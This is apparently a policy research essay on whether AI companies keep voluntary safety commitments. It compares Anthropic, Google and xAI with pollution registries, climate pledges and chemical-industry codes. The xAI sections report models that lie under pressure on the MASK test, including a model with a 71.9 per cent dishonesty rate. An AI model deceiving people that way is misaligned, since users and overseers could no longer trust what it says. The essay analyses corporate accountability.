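In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard their safety policies "once they become inconvenient". They argued that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post published on the day of the revision, Karnofsky replies that Anthropic never claimed to be "binding ourselves to the mast", though he concedes that people could easily get that impression. The company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A footnote to version 2.2 supports him. In it, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection and so posed a serious risk to the world.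 But the footnote was far less prominent than the pledge, which appeared in the first sentence of the document. Anthropic's announcement also did not claim that any competitor had met the footnote's conditions, and the company relied instead on its general power to change the policy.

Still, the promise did impose some constraint. Anthropic developed better filters for dangerous biological questions to meet the ASL-3 standard and put them into effect in May 2025. Karnofsky's account of pressure to call models safe is further evidence, since people would not feel that pressure under a rule they were free to ignore.

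Anthropic seems to have kept to the constraint while it was manageable. It describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, and says it chose to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Even at ASL-3, it narrowed the promise shortly before it had to keep it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month as the new safeguards, excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers whom ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk, which may be correct. But because the change came in the month the rule first applied, outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting the rule or making it easier to meet.

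A notice period would help hold companies to their published commitments. If Anthropic had to announce any weakening of its policy at least six months before it took effect, the old promise would still apply during that time, and a model already close to a threshold would probably come under the old rule. Anthropic moved slightly in the other direction when it allowed itself to publish a revision on the day it takes effect.

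### Whether recording promises discourages them

Recording broken promises may end up punishing the companies that promise most. In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule, under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. The apparent breach was easy to catch because xAI had given a number, and another company could conclude that it is safer not to give one. DeepSeek has published no framework and did not sign at Seoul, so a list of broken safety promises might not mention it.

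The usual reply is that a registry should record silence as well as breaches. The two kinds of record look quite different for these companies:

| Company | What it promised | What happened | Record of breaches and retreats | Record that includes silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To pause if it lacked adequate safeguards | Withdrew the promise | One retreat | Promised, then withdrew |
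| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time | Released one that scored 71.9% | One breach | Promised, reportedly broke it |
| Mistral | To publish a framework | Published none | One breach | Promised, did not deliver |
| DeepSeek | No framework promised | No framework published | Nothing | Never promised |

Recording which companies have made no promise should help, as long as they lose less reputation for silence than for breaking a promise. Suppose a company gains one point of reputation for keeping a precise promise and loses one for breaking it. If it expects to keep the promise with probability p, its expected gain from making it is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the registry ignores silence, a company that promises nothing gains and loses nothing, so it should promise only if p is above 0.5. If the registry records silence and the company loses half a point for it, promising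 is better whenever 2p − 1 is above −0.5, which means p above 0.25. More companies would then make promises, including some that will probably break them. If companies lost a full point for silence, even one with almost no intention of keeping its word would do better to promise.

Suppose the company can also make a vague promise that nobody can show it has broken, and the public gives it half a point for doing so. A precise promise then has to earn more than half a point to be worth making, so p must be above 0.75, whether or not the registry records silence. The numbers are invented, but the problem does not depend on them. Recording silence discourages companies from saying nothing, but they can respond with vague promises.

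Limited evidence suggests that being listed as having no framework puts little pressure on a company to publish one. Of the seven Seoul signatories that METR listed without a framework in early 2025, only Nvidia, a late signatory, had published one by December, about nine months later.

Being ranked last may put slightly more pressure on a company. Mistral had ignored repeated requests to complete the Future of Life Institute's survey, but it responded when the news agency AFP asked about its last place in the institute's index. In AFP's story, which NDTV published as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral gave the thin explanation that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, which users can download and modify.

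News coverage can undo some of the benefit. The institute penalises silence. It gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F for their safety frameworks, and Anthropic a B-. But the summary WBUR published named only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies that had made pledges and weakened them. A retreat is more newsworthy than silence, so a listener could have come away thinking worse of Anthropic than of DeepSeek.

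It is harder to show that records have made promises vaguer. Anthropic's policy has become less specific. In October 2024 it replaced fixed figures for how thoroughly to test a model with general requirements, and in version 3.0 it replaced lists of future controls with a call for strong safety arguments. But the first change came four months before The Midas Project graded the Seoul signatories. Anthropic's stated reason was that specific methods go out of date, and it did not mention critics or trackers. The difficulty of keeping precise promises seems enough to explain the changes, even without the embarrassment of breaking them.

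The Frontier Compliance Framework is better evidence that companies promise less when more depends on their promises. If Gallagher describes it accurately, Anthropic promised less in this framework, which the law obliged it to follow, than in a document it could freely abandon. Any registry that gained real influence over companies should expect the same reaction. It could reduce the problem by giving credit only for promises that someone can check and marking the rest as uncheckable. It should also list withdrawals separately from breaches, with the date and the company's reasons, because Anthropic gave outsiders notice of its retreat, while xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 without such notice.

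## Whether broken AI commitments cost companies their reputation

The main consequence a company could face for breaking most voluntary commitments is damage to its reputation. For that to happen, someone has to notice the breach, and the news has to reach people whose choices matter to the company, such as its customers. Those people then have to blame the right company for the right thing and act in a way that harms it.

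The effect of a broken commitment shrinks at each step between the breach and the loss of customers. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that anyone notices the breach, the news reaches half of the company's customers, half of those understand what the company did wrong, and a fifth of those leave. The company should then expect to lose 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 per cent, of its customers. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a registry's effect may be limited. If perfect records made detection certain, the expected loss would rise only to 5 per cent. If detection stayed at 80 per cent but the news reached every customer, the expected loss would be 8 per cent.

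### What each audience could withhold

Customers can refuse to pay for a model, but many people use one because their employer or a software maker chose it. When xAI launched its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, programmers could use it through seven coding tools, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Grok Code Fast 1*. The makers of those tools mattered more to xAI than any single programmer. Microsoft offered the model to business customers on a catalogue page, *Grok Code Fast 1*, that links to xAI's model card, which includes the test result that broke xAI's own rule. Google competes with xAI but also offers several later Grok models, according to Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*.

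Investors can respond to a broken commitment by refusing to invest or by demanding a lower valuation. However, they may prefer a breach if keeping the promise would delay a product, which is why Hermle and Leicht expected companies to set aside their safety policies. There is little public evidence that investors have punished an AI company for breaking a commitment.

Employees may be the first to know about a breach, and they can leave. Skilled researchers are expensive to replace. *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, an essay by a researcher who resigned over a military deal, also describes a senior colleague who had pledged never to support killer robots and who stayed. The essay is one person's account, and it concerns military work rather than a published safety commitment.

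Governments can withhold contracts and cooperation from AI companies, but the companies probably have more to lose from new regulation. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned in April 2025 that lawmakers would have to impose transparency requirements if developers kept failing to meet their own. Journalists can withhold only favourable coverage, but they matter mainly because the other audiences mostly learn about breaches from them.

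### Audience costs and costly signals

The political scientist James Fearon studied a similar problem in international crises. His 1994 article analysed "audience costs", the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. A leader who might lose office by backing down has a reason to carry out the threat, so an adversary has a reason to believe it. The threat is then a "costly signal", meaning one too risky for a bluffer to send. Fearon argued that democracies can send such signals more easily because voters can remove their leaders.

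Fearon later distinguished signals that harm the sender immediately, such as moving troops, from signals that harm the sender only if it backs down. An AI company sends the first kind when it delays a release so that outsiders can test the model. A published promise is the second kind, so it should convince nobody if breaking it does the company little harm. Suppose a promise attracts 5 per cent more customers and breaking it loses 4 per cent, as in the example above. A company that never intends to keep the promise still gains by making it, so outsiders cannot use the promise to tell careful companies from careless ones.

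Michael Tomz tested audience costs in survey experiments published in 2007. His American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. In one version, the US president stayed out, and in another he threatened to use force and then did nothing. Respondents disapproved more of the president who had made the empty threat, although the invasion ended the same way, and they disapproved more the further he had escalated. Their reasons suggested that they cared about their country's reputation.

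Tomz's comparison separates the public's disapproval of a broken promise from its dislike of the outcome. An equivalent study for AI would compare a company that promised a safety report and released a model without one to a company that also released a model without a report but had never promised one.

Tomz's result might not carry over to companies, for several reasons. Tomz told his respondents about both the threat and the retreat, whereas most customers of an AI company probably never hear about its promises. Customers do not share in a supplier's reputation the way citizens share in their country's, and they may even benefit if a breach gets them a better model sooner. Expressing disapproval in a survey takes almost no effort, while replacing a model that runs inside a company's software takes work. A company can also often dispute that it broke a commitment, whereas it is obvious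 whether a president sent troops. Companies are more exposed than presidents in one respect, because some customers can leave at any time while voters have to wait for an election.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, without a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that this appeared to break the White House commitments, the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments, which all include public reporting on what models can and cannot do. TIME and Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported much of what followed.

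| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model |
| 2 April | A spokesperson tells Fortune that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | A Google executive explains the missing report by calling the release "experimental" |
| 9 April | Fortune publishes Nolan and Kahn's article |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, 22 days after the release |
| 28 April | Google adds a 17-page document on specific safety tests |
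| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 29 August | The campaign group PauseAI publishes a protest letter from 60 UK parliamentarians |
| November | Google releases Gemini 3 Pro and publishes its model card and a separate safety report |

Google first argued that an experimental release is meant to collect feedback, and that the model card would appear at the real launch. This defence was weak, because within days Google had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions. Google had a better argument in the wording of its promises, because none of the three texts sets a date for the report. A company that publishes one after 22 days can therefore claim to have kept its word. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said that the company would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available.

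The parliamentarians asked Google to close this gap by defining deployment as the moment the public can use a model, committing to a timetable for safety reports, and naming its outside testers and their testing dates. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had checked the model. It then told TIME that the institute had received the model only after the public release.

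Google's conduct did improve. It published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) in the same month as the model, and wrote there that the card contained more essential information than earlier ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered severe risks separately.

Showing that exposure caused the improvement is harder. The first card appeared a week after Fortune's article, but Google had already said that a report was coming, although only when Fortune asked. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which gives results as of July 2025 for a slower mode that uses more computation on hard problems, was prepared before the letter came. New EU duties for developers of general-purpose models also took effect in August 2025. Press criticism may well have helped, but what Google did in November can be explained without the letter.

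Exposure most clearly affected what Google disclosed. The company had earlier failed to answer a question about whether governments had tested the model. When TIME asked in connection with the letter, Google named three outside testers (Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis) and acknowledged the institute's late access. The parliamentarians and a reporter briefly acted as a forum in Bovens's sense, though they could not have compelled an answer.

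The British government does not appear to have withheld anything from Google either. TIME noted that it had already delayed its planned AI regulation to align more closely with the Trump administration. In December 2025, less than four months after the letter, Google DeepMind (2025) announced further joint research with the UK AI Security Institute. The institute needs access to models, so refusing to cooperate with Google could have hurt the government as well.

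Which company campaigners target also depends partly on where they live. The choice of Google had little to do with how serious its breach was. OpenAI's report on its Deep Research tool that February was also 22 days late, and by late August xAI had gone weeks without a report on its Grok 4 model, according to TIME. PauseAI UK's director said his group had focused on Google because it was close by, as DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

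### The Deep Think update

Fewer people seem to have noticed when Google relied on an older model's evaluations for its February 2026 update to Deep Think, though its safety framework arguably required new ones. The facts were also harder to establish. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) explains how the company measured the benchmark results, but Google published no safety results. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI asked publicly whether he had missed the system card. He added that companies that disclose nothing should not escape scrutiny while those that disclose risks face it.

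The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google corrected its first statement in the dispute. By his account, the company then maintained that its framework did not require new tests, but said it had run some anyway and would share them shortly.

A week after the update, Google published a card for a new model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), which reports a full evaluation "focusing on Deep Think mode". The evaluation found that the model had not reached any of the framework's critical capability levels, the points at which it could enable severe harm. In cyber tests, Deep Think mode did considerably worse than the ordinary model once Google accounted for running costs. If these results are right, the week without a report probably exposed the public to little extra danger. But Google's critics could not have known this at the time,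 and the evidence still comes from Google.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were focusing on the wrong issue. He argued that a model's abilities depend on how much computation it uses to answer, so anyone who built a suitable system and paid to run it could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. He therefore wanted developers to test a model at high levels of spending before its first release. This is a good argument about testing, but it assumes that Deep Think was the old model with more computation. Mowshowitz concluded that it had instead been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects the same. As long as Google's critics did not know which model they were judging, they could hardly say which promise Google had broken.

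Exposure led Google to change its explanation within days. It may have had little other effect, since Google would presumably have published a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro anyway. Mowshowitz found that card thin, with summaries instead of detailed results. In April, Google revised its safety framework, for the first time without a press release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes the new version as better overall but still dependent on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. No public evidence connects the revision to the Deep Think dispute.

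### xAI's deadlines and its 50 per cent limit

xAI broke several promises in a row in 2025.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 | On the Seoul deadline, xAI publishes only a draft framework and promises an update within three months |
| May 2025 | The three months pass without an update |
| July 2025 | xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report |
| 20 August 2025 | xAI publishes a finished framework with a 50 per cent limit on dishonesty |
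| 28 August 2025 | xAI announces Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent |
| 30 December 2025 | xAI repeats the limit in a framework for California's law |
| 30 June 2026 | A new xAI framework takes effect, without the limit in its rules on loss of control |

The draft from xAI (2025) applied only to future models "not currently in development", so it did not constrain anything xAI was then building. Dataconomy's *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline* (2025) covered the missed update, and *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted the missing Grok 4 report with Musk's warnings about AI. A month after Nolan's article, xAI published a framework and a Grok 4 model card. The coverage may have sped this up, but that summer xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which requires a framework.

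In that framework, xAI (2025) measured dishonesty with MASK, a test that asks a model the same question twice, first neutrally and then under pressure to lie. In one item, the model plays a marketing assistant for a zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model contradicts a belief it otherwise expresses consistently.

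xAI wrote in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that it did not expect the model to be widely used as a general-purpose assistant, so the result did not "pose serious concerns". But the framework has no exception for coding models, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that the model could serve as a general-purpose chatbot. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts on its own, as coding models often do.

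The timing may have been worse than the usual account suggests. xAI said in its launch announcement that it had quietly released the model the week before under the codename "sonic", so programmers could have been using a version of it within days of the framework's publication, or even earlier. xAI replaced the model several times during this period, and the 71.9 per cent figure applies only to the final version.

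*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch blog, drew attention to the breach. It also pointed out that xAI had edited the Grok 4 card without announcing it. A day or two after publishing the card, the company removed a statement that the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model, and left the card's date unchanged. xAI had not replied a week after the post first appeared, according to the blog's later copy. The company may have judged the critics' audience too small to need an answer.

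The post also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the danger of a model secretly pursuing its own goals, and that a 50 per cent limit would be far too lax even on a relevant test. This would partly excuse xAI, although the company did not make the argument itself. If the post is right, breaking the rule did little harm, and a customer who understood this might reasonably have ignored the breach. But the breach still showed how xAI treated a condition it had set for itself days earlier.

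xAI's next results were close to the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives that model a dishonesty rate of 47 per cent when it reasons before answering, but 63 per cent when it does not. Gallagher reports 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking (she calls this an honesty rate, but evidently means dishonesty). Two scores just under 50 suggest that xAI was paying attention to the limit, though the 63 per cent is another apparent breach. Criticism is one possible reason. Another is that the company was simply trying to follow its own rule, which xAI (2025) kept in December in a framework that Californian law would require it to follow.

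By mid-2026 xAI had removed the limit from its rules on loss of control. Its new framework bases the decision to release a model on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence" (xAI, 2026), a commitment that outsiders would find much harder to catch xAI breaking. This fits the worry that exposing precise promises makes companies write vaguer ones. But xAI had also rewritten the document around the EU code, and xAI's critics had called MASK a bad test, so it may have dropped the limit for reasons other than embarrassment.

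Other parts of xAI's conduct improved. The company published the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and organised the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) around its framework. When it corrected a MASK result in August 2026, it listed the correction in the change log of the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). A year earlier, it had edited the Grok 4 card without noting the change.

### Why growing revenue does not settle the question

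AI companies have grown quickly despite these disputes. Gallagher reports that OpenAI was worth $730 billion and that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annualised revenue soon after it dropped its pledge to pause. One might conclude from this that weakening or breaking a commitment does a company no harm.

Revenue growth after a company breaks a commitment doesn't show whether the breach hurt it, because nobody can observe what the company would have earned if it had kept its word. Suppose revenue doubles from $10 billion to $20 billion in the year after a breach, but would have reached $21 billion without it. The breach cost the company $1 billion in revenue despite the strong growth. Demand for AI has grown so fast that it could hide much larger losses.

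Breaking a commitment may also increase revenue. For example, a company that skips a safety report to release a model three weeks sooner might gain $2 billion in sales and lose $1 billion because of damage to its reputation. Its accounts would show only the $1 billion net gain. The reputational loss would be real but too small to deter the company, and deterrence is what matters for accountability.

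Timing and price can also hide damage to a company's reputation. A business customer with an annual contract might not leave until months after the company breaks a commitment, and a government might respond years later with a law. Grok Code Fast 1 was free in the seven coding tools at launch, so heavy use would not show that programmers trusted xAI enough to pay.

Even when a customer leaves, outsiders may not know why. Mowshowitz mentions in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, cancelled his subscription to Google's most expensive AI plan. Mowshowitz lists the cancellation among users' complaints about the product and does not give Brundage's reason. If Brundage cancelled over the missing safety report, Google lost a customer over a broken commitment, but its sales figures would look the same if he had preferred a competitor's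 model.

An experiment modelled on Tomz's would be more informative. Researchers could randomly assign business buyers to read about one of two otherwise identical AI companies. Both companies would have released a model without a safety report, but only one would have promised to publish one. If fewer buyers would sign a contract with the company that had promised, the difference would measure the effect of breaking the promise. The result would probably be an upper estimate, because every buyer would know about the breach and none would have to pay to switch.

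## What pollution registers and climate pledges show about public pressure

Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on AI companies. But researchers have studied for decades how companies behave when the public can read about their pollution or their climate promises. Those records, like records of most AI commitments, can change a company's conduct mainly by provoking a public reaction.

### What an American plant files

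The Toxics Release Inventory is a public database of the toxic chemicals that American plants release. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law requires plants to disclose their emissions but doesn't limit them, although other environmental laws set some limits.

A plant generally has to file if it has at least ten full-time employees and, within a year, makes or processes 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or uses 10,000 pounds of it in some other way. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, Form R is a detailed report on one chemical, while Form A is a short certificate that the plant doesn't have to give those details. A paint factory that processed 30,000 pounds of toluene last year would normally file a Form R stating how much toluene went into the air, water and soil, and how much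 the factory recycled, burned for energy or treated. It would have to file again a year later.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must publish the results. EPA's *2006 TRI Public Data Release* lists 22,880 facilities that reported disposing of or otherwise releasing a total of 4.25 billion pounds of chemicals in one year. Because they all report in pounds and on the same schedule, a local journalist can find the plant that releases the most in a county in minutes, without interpreting a company's promises.

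The first figures, published in June 1989, gave journalists and investors new information. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) found that reporters were more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. On the day of the release, the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value relative to what the movement of the whole market would have predicted.

That is a small sum for a large chemical company, and it does not show that any plant became cleaner. Investors may simply have expected lawsuits or tighter regulation. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* points out that the early research consisted mainly of share-price studies like Hamilton's. Such studies are better at measuring how much market value companies lost than how they responded.

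### How much of the fall was real

Reported emissions fell by about 40 per cent between 1988 and 1999, but changes in the reporting rules make such comparisons difficult. The EPA has added many chemicals to the reporting list, which raises the total and can hide a real fall, so careful analysts count only the chemicals that were on the list throughout. Looser rules can lower the total even when emissions have not fallen. In December 2006, for example, the EPA let more plants use the short Form A, which could remove figures from the public record.

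Plants may also pollute less because they produce less. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) presents a telephone survey of facilities about their reported reductions, and attributes part of these to changes in how plants operated and part to changes in production levels. If a plant pollutes less because it makes half as much paint, the reduction is not evidence that publicity changed its behaviour.

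Misreporting is harder to measure, because plants report on themselves and often estimate their emissions. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Plants reported large drops in emissions that did not always appear in the monitor readings.

De Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many collections of numbers that range from very small to very large, the first digit is d with a probability of log10(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30 per cent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent begin with 9. If the monitors' readings for a chemical show this kind of decline, the plants' reports should show it too, but the reports for lead and nitric acid did not.

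Neither test proves that anyone lied. A monitor also picks up chemicals from other sources, and a manager who rounds an honest estimate can change the pattern of first digits. Plants that failed to file probably mattered less. An enforcement programme in Minnesota found many of them, but they tended to be small polluters and hardly affected the totals.

None of this research gives a figure for how much of the reported 40 per cent fall was real. Emissions probably fell, but by less than plants reported. Publicity was probably one cause among several, since regulators were also tightening ordinary pollution rules in the 1990s.

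Publicity was more likely to work here than in most industries, because people who live near a plant have a personal reason to read its figures. After a 1998 change expanded the inventory, news coverage lowered the sale prices of homes near the largest reported polluters, but only within half a mile. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) studied 25,523 plants and found that having more newspapers nearby increased press coverage of a plant's emissions. If managers expect such coverage, as Campa's model assumes, they have a reason to cut emissions before any appears.

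### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Corporate climate targets are closer to AI commitments, because companies choose whether to set them and, mostly, whether to report on them. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies with targets that ended in 2020. They took the targets from CDP, a nonprofit that asks companies to complete a yearly climate questionnaire. The study included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 per cent of a company's direct emissions, or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

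| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Had news coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Dropped without an outcome | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

More than three times as many companies dropped their target as admitted to CDP that they had missed it. Finnair, for example, did not mention its old target in its financial statements when 2020 came, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set new targets for 2025 and 2045.

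Some companies that dropped a target replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. Jiang and colleagues could work out the results of some dropped targets from the companies' disclosed emissions. Of these targets, 63 per cent would have been missed and the rest would have been met. The pandemic was not the main reason companies dropped their targets, because only 15 per cent of these companies stopped reporting in 2020.

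Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports from 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Only 26 of the 78 acknowledged the failure, and 16 of those used plain words such as "failed" or "missed".

Missing a target had almost no detectable consequences. Share prices and trading volumes did not react significantly when the outcomes became available. Companies that missed their targets did not get significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders, worse press or lower scores from the study's two rating agencies than companies that met them. The only exception was that one agency, MSCI, gave lower scores to companies that had missed an easy target.

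After announcing a target, however, companies received more favorable press on environmental matters and higher environmental scores from both agencies. The press covered 89 companies' announcements but only 51 companies' outcomes. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target and then miss it without penalty. Jiang and colleagues also found that companies that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which would make sense if they had noticed how rarely anyone checked the outcomes.

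It is less clear whether investors like these announcements. Jiang and colleagues found no significant share-price reaction to the targets for 2020. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, a later study of 2,417 announcements by the same researchers, found that share prices fell, and fell further for companies with more credible disclosures. The Regulatory Review's *SBTi, Climate Pledges, and Share Prices* reports little evidence that joining a target-setting scheme affected the share prices of large American companies. Other research on American companies has found that pledges raise share prices. If the later study is right, investors see a credible target as a cost, so they are unlikely to punish a company for abandoning one.

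The three companies whose failures made the news were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Over the twelve trading days around the articles about them, Kraft Heinz's shares did 5.8 per cent worse than expected and FedEx's 4.2 per cent worse. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases prove very little, but they suggest that news coverage of a failure can hurt a company. Unfortunately, all three companies had acknowledged their failures in their own reports, so the press punished companies that had been candid and missed the 320 that said nothing.

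Laws requiring general environmental disclosure did not stop companies from dropping their targets without reporting an outcome. In countries with such laws, 34 per cent of the companies did so, compared with 22 per cent elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to let a target disappear than to miss it. If so, disclosure laws need to require companies to report the outcome of each target.

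The public can't easily identify the companies in the researchers' data. Columbia News Service reports that the researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming those companies, and that CDP has removed the limited search it once offered the public.

### Naming companies whose pledges lapsed

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks companies' climate targets against the Paris Agreement, has tried to make it harder for companies to let a commitment lapse unnoticed. A company first commits publicly to setting a target, then has 24 months to submit one for SBTi to validate. Until early 2023, SBTi deleted companies that missed the deadline from its public list without announcing it. It now keeps them on the list with the label "commitment removed".

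*A Dynamic, Survivorship Bias-Free View on Science-Based Targets* (Kaspereit, 2025) had to recover the deleted entries from old copies of the list in the Wayback Machine. Of 3,620 captures, 2,241 had not saved the table of companies. The rest showed that a researcher who relied on a single later copy could miss up to a quarter of the companies listed earlier. Since June 2024, a test that blocks automated visitors has kept the archive from saving the list. SBTi's own labels now preserve most of the history, but outsiders depend on SBTi to keep those labels.

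SBTi announced the labels in November 2022 and let companies withdraw without one until the end of January 2023. Few seem to have hurried to do so, since Kaspereit's count of silently absent companies rose only from 68 to 79 in February. Most managers either did not notice the change or were not very afraid of the label.

In March 2024, SBTi labelled 239 companies that had missed the deadline for a net-zero target, including Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart. Bloomberg's *CO2 watchdog delists net zero pledges of more than 200 companies* reports that they made up 41 per cent of 590 companies. The 239 companies had failed to submit a plan on time, which is different from failing to cut emissions. Similarly, 40 per cent of the Seoul promise's signatories still had no framework ten months after the deadline.

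Public labelling brought few of the companies back. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* (2025) reports that only 17 of the 239 had obtained a validated net-zero target. Fourteen companies, including Unilever, had since had a nearer-term target validated. Some turned to other schemes. Carrefour, for example, had its interim targets validated under a standard that the French government first developed, although its pledges leave out emissions from suppliers and customers. Seven of the ten companies that Trellis contacted did not reply.

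Microsoft responded publicly in *On Science Based Targets Initiative’s removal of net zero commitment* (2024), saying that its goals had not changed and that it still had a validated near-term target. Companies also had some reasonable excuses. In an SBTi survey reported in edie's *Hundreds of businesses drop net zero commitments due to Scope 3 challenges*, 54 per cent of respondents named emissions from suppliers and customers as a major barrier, and 53 per cent named uncertainty about future technology.

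The labels may still have influenced other companies. SBTi told Trellis that net-zero submissions more than doubled in 2024 and grew by almost another 30 per cent in part of 2025. At least in this case, publishing a list of lapsed pledges did not stop companies from making new ones. Net Zero Tracker's *Intent to integrity* (2024) is also less critical of companies that back away from climate claims, because many were withdrawing carbon-neutrality claims that they could not support.

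### A chemical industry code without sanctions

In 1989, after the Bhopal disaster, the American chemical industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. The practices specified actions but not results. For example, they called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. By the time of the leading study of the programme, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

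*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the Toxics Release Inventory to check whether members became cleaner. It covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By 1996, 160 of the companies were members.

King and Lenox first weighted each chemical by how dangerous it is, dividing the pounds released by the size of spill that would trigger an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that released 10 pounds of arsenic and 5,000 pounds of the alcohol would score 10/1 + 5,000/5,000 = 11. They then estimated the normal score for a plant of the same size in the same line of business. If that was 8, this plant was dirtier than expected by 3 (before King and Lenox standardised the scores). A company improved on this measure if its plants became cleaner relative to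 their peers.

Dirtier companies were more likely to join Responsible Care, and members then improved no faster than non-members. In the simpler models, members improved significantly more slowly. In models that compared each company with itself over time, the difference was no longer significant, partly because only the few companies that joined or left could be used to estimate the effect. The evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up members' improvement is therefore stronger than the evidence that it slowed it.

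King and Lenox also compared total emissions before and after the programme began. From 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by 10.8 percentage points. Members' rate rose by 9.1 points less, or only 1.7 points. The whole industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members' emissions could have credited the code for the fall.

A more favourable explanation is that members reported more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to companies outside it and pushed them to improve. But they think it more likely that some members used the code as a "smoke screen". Membership made companies look alike, so a poor performer could share the group's good name without doing what the code required. The White House commitments could have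 the same effect, since Apple and OpenAI both signed them but Wang and colleagues gave the two companies very different scores.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with a nuclear industry body set up after the Three Mile Island accident. By one account, that body greatly reduced the risk of accidents. It twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that an industry code probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders" who can see how each company performs.

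In 2002 an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that the chemical industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped the programme improve. If so, the inventory eventually helped reform the voluntary code, but only because a law had forced members and non-members to publish the same figures.

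### Which conditions AI commitments meet

These cases differ in whether outsiders had comparable numbers, whether companies had to file them regularly, whether anyone nearby had a reason to read them, and whether there was a known final date.

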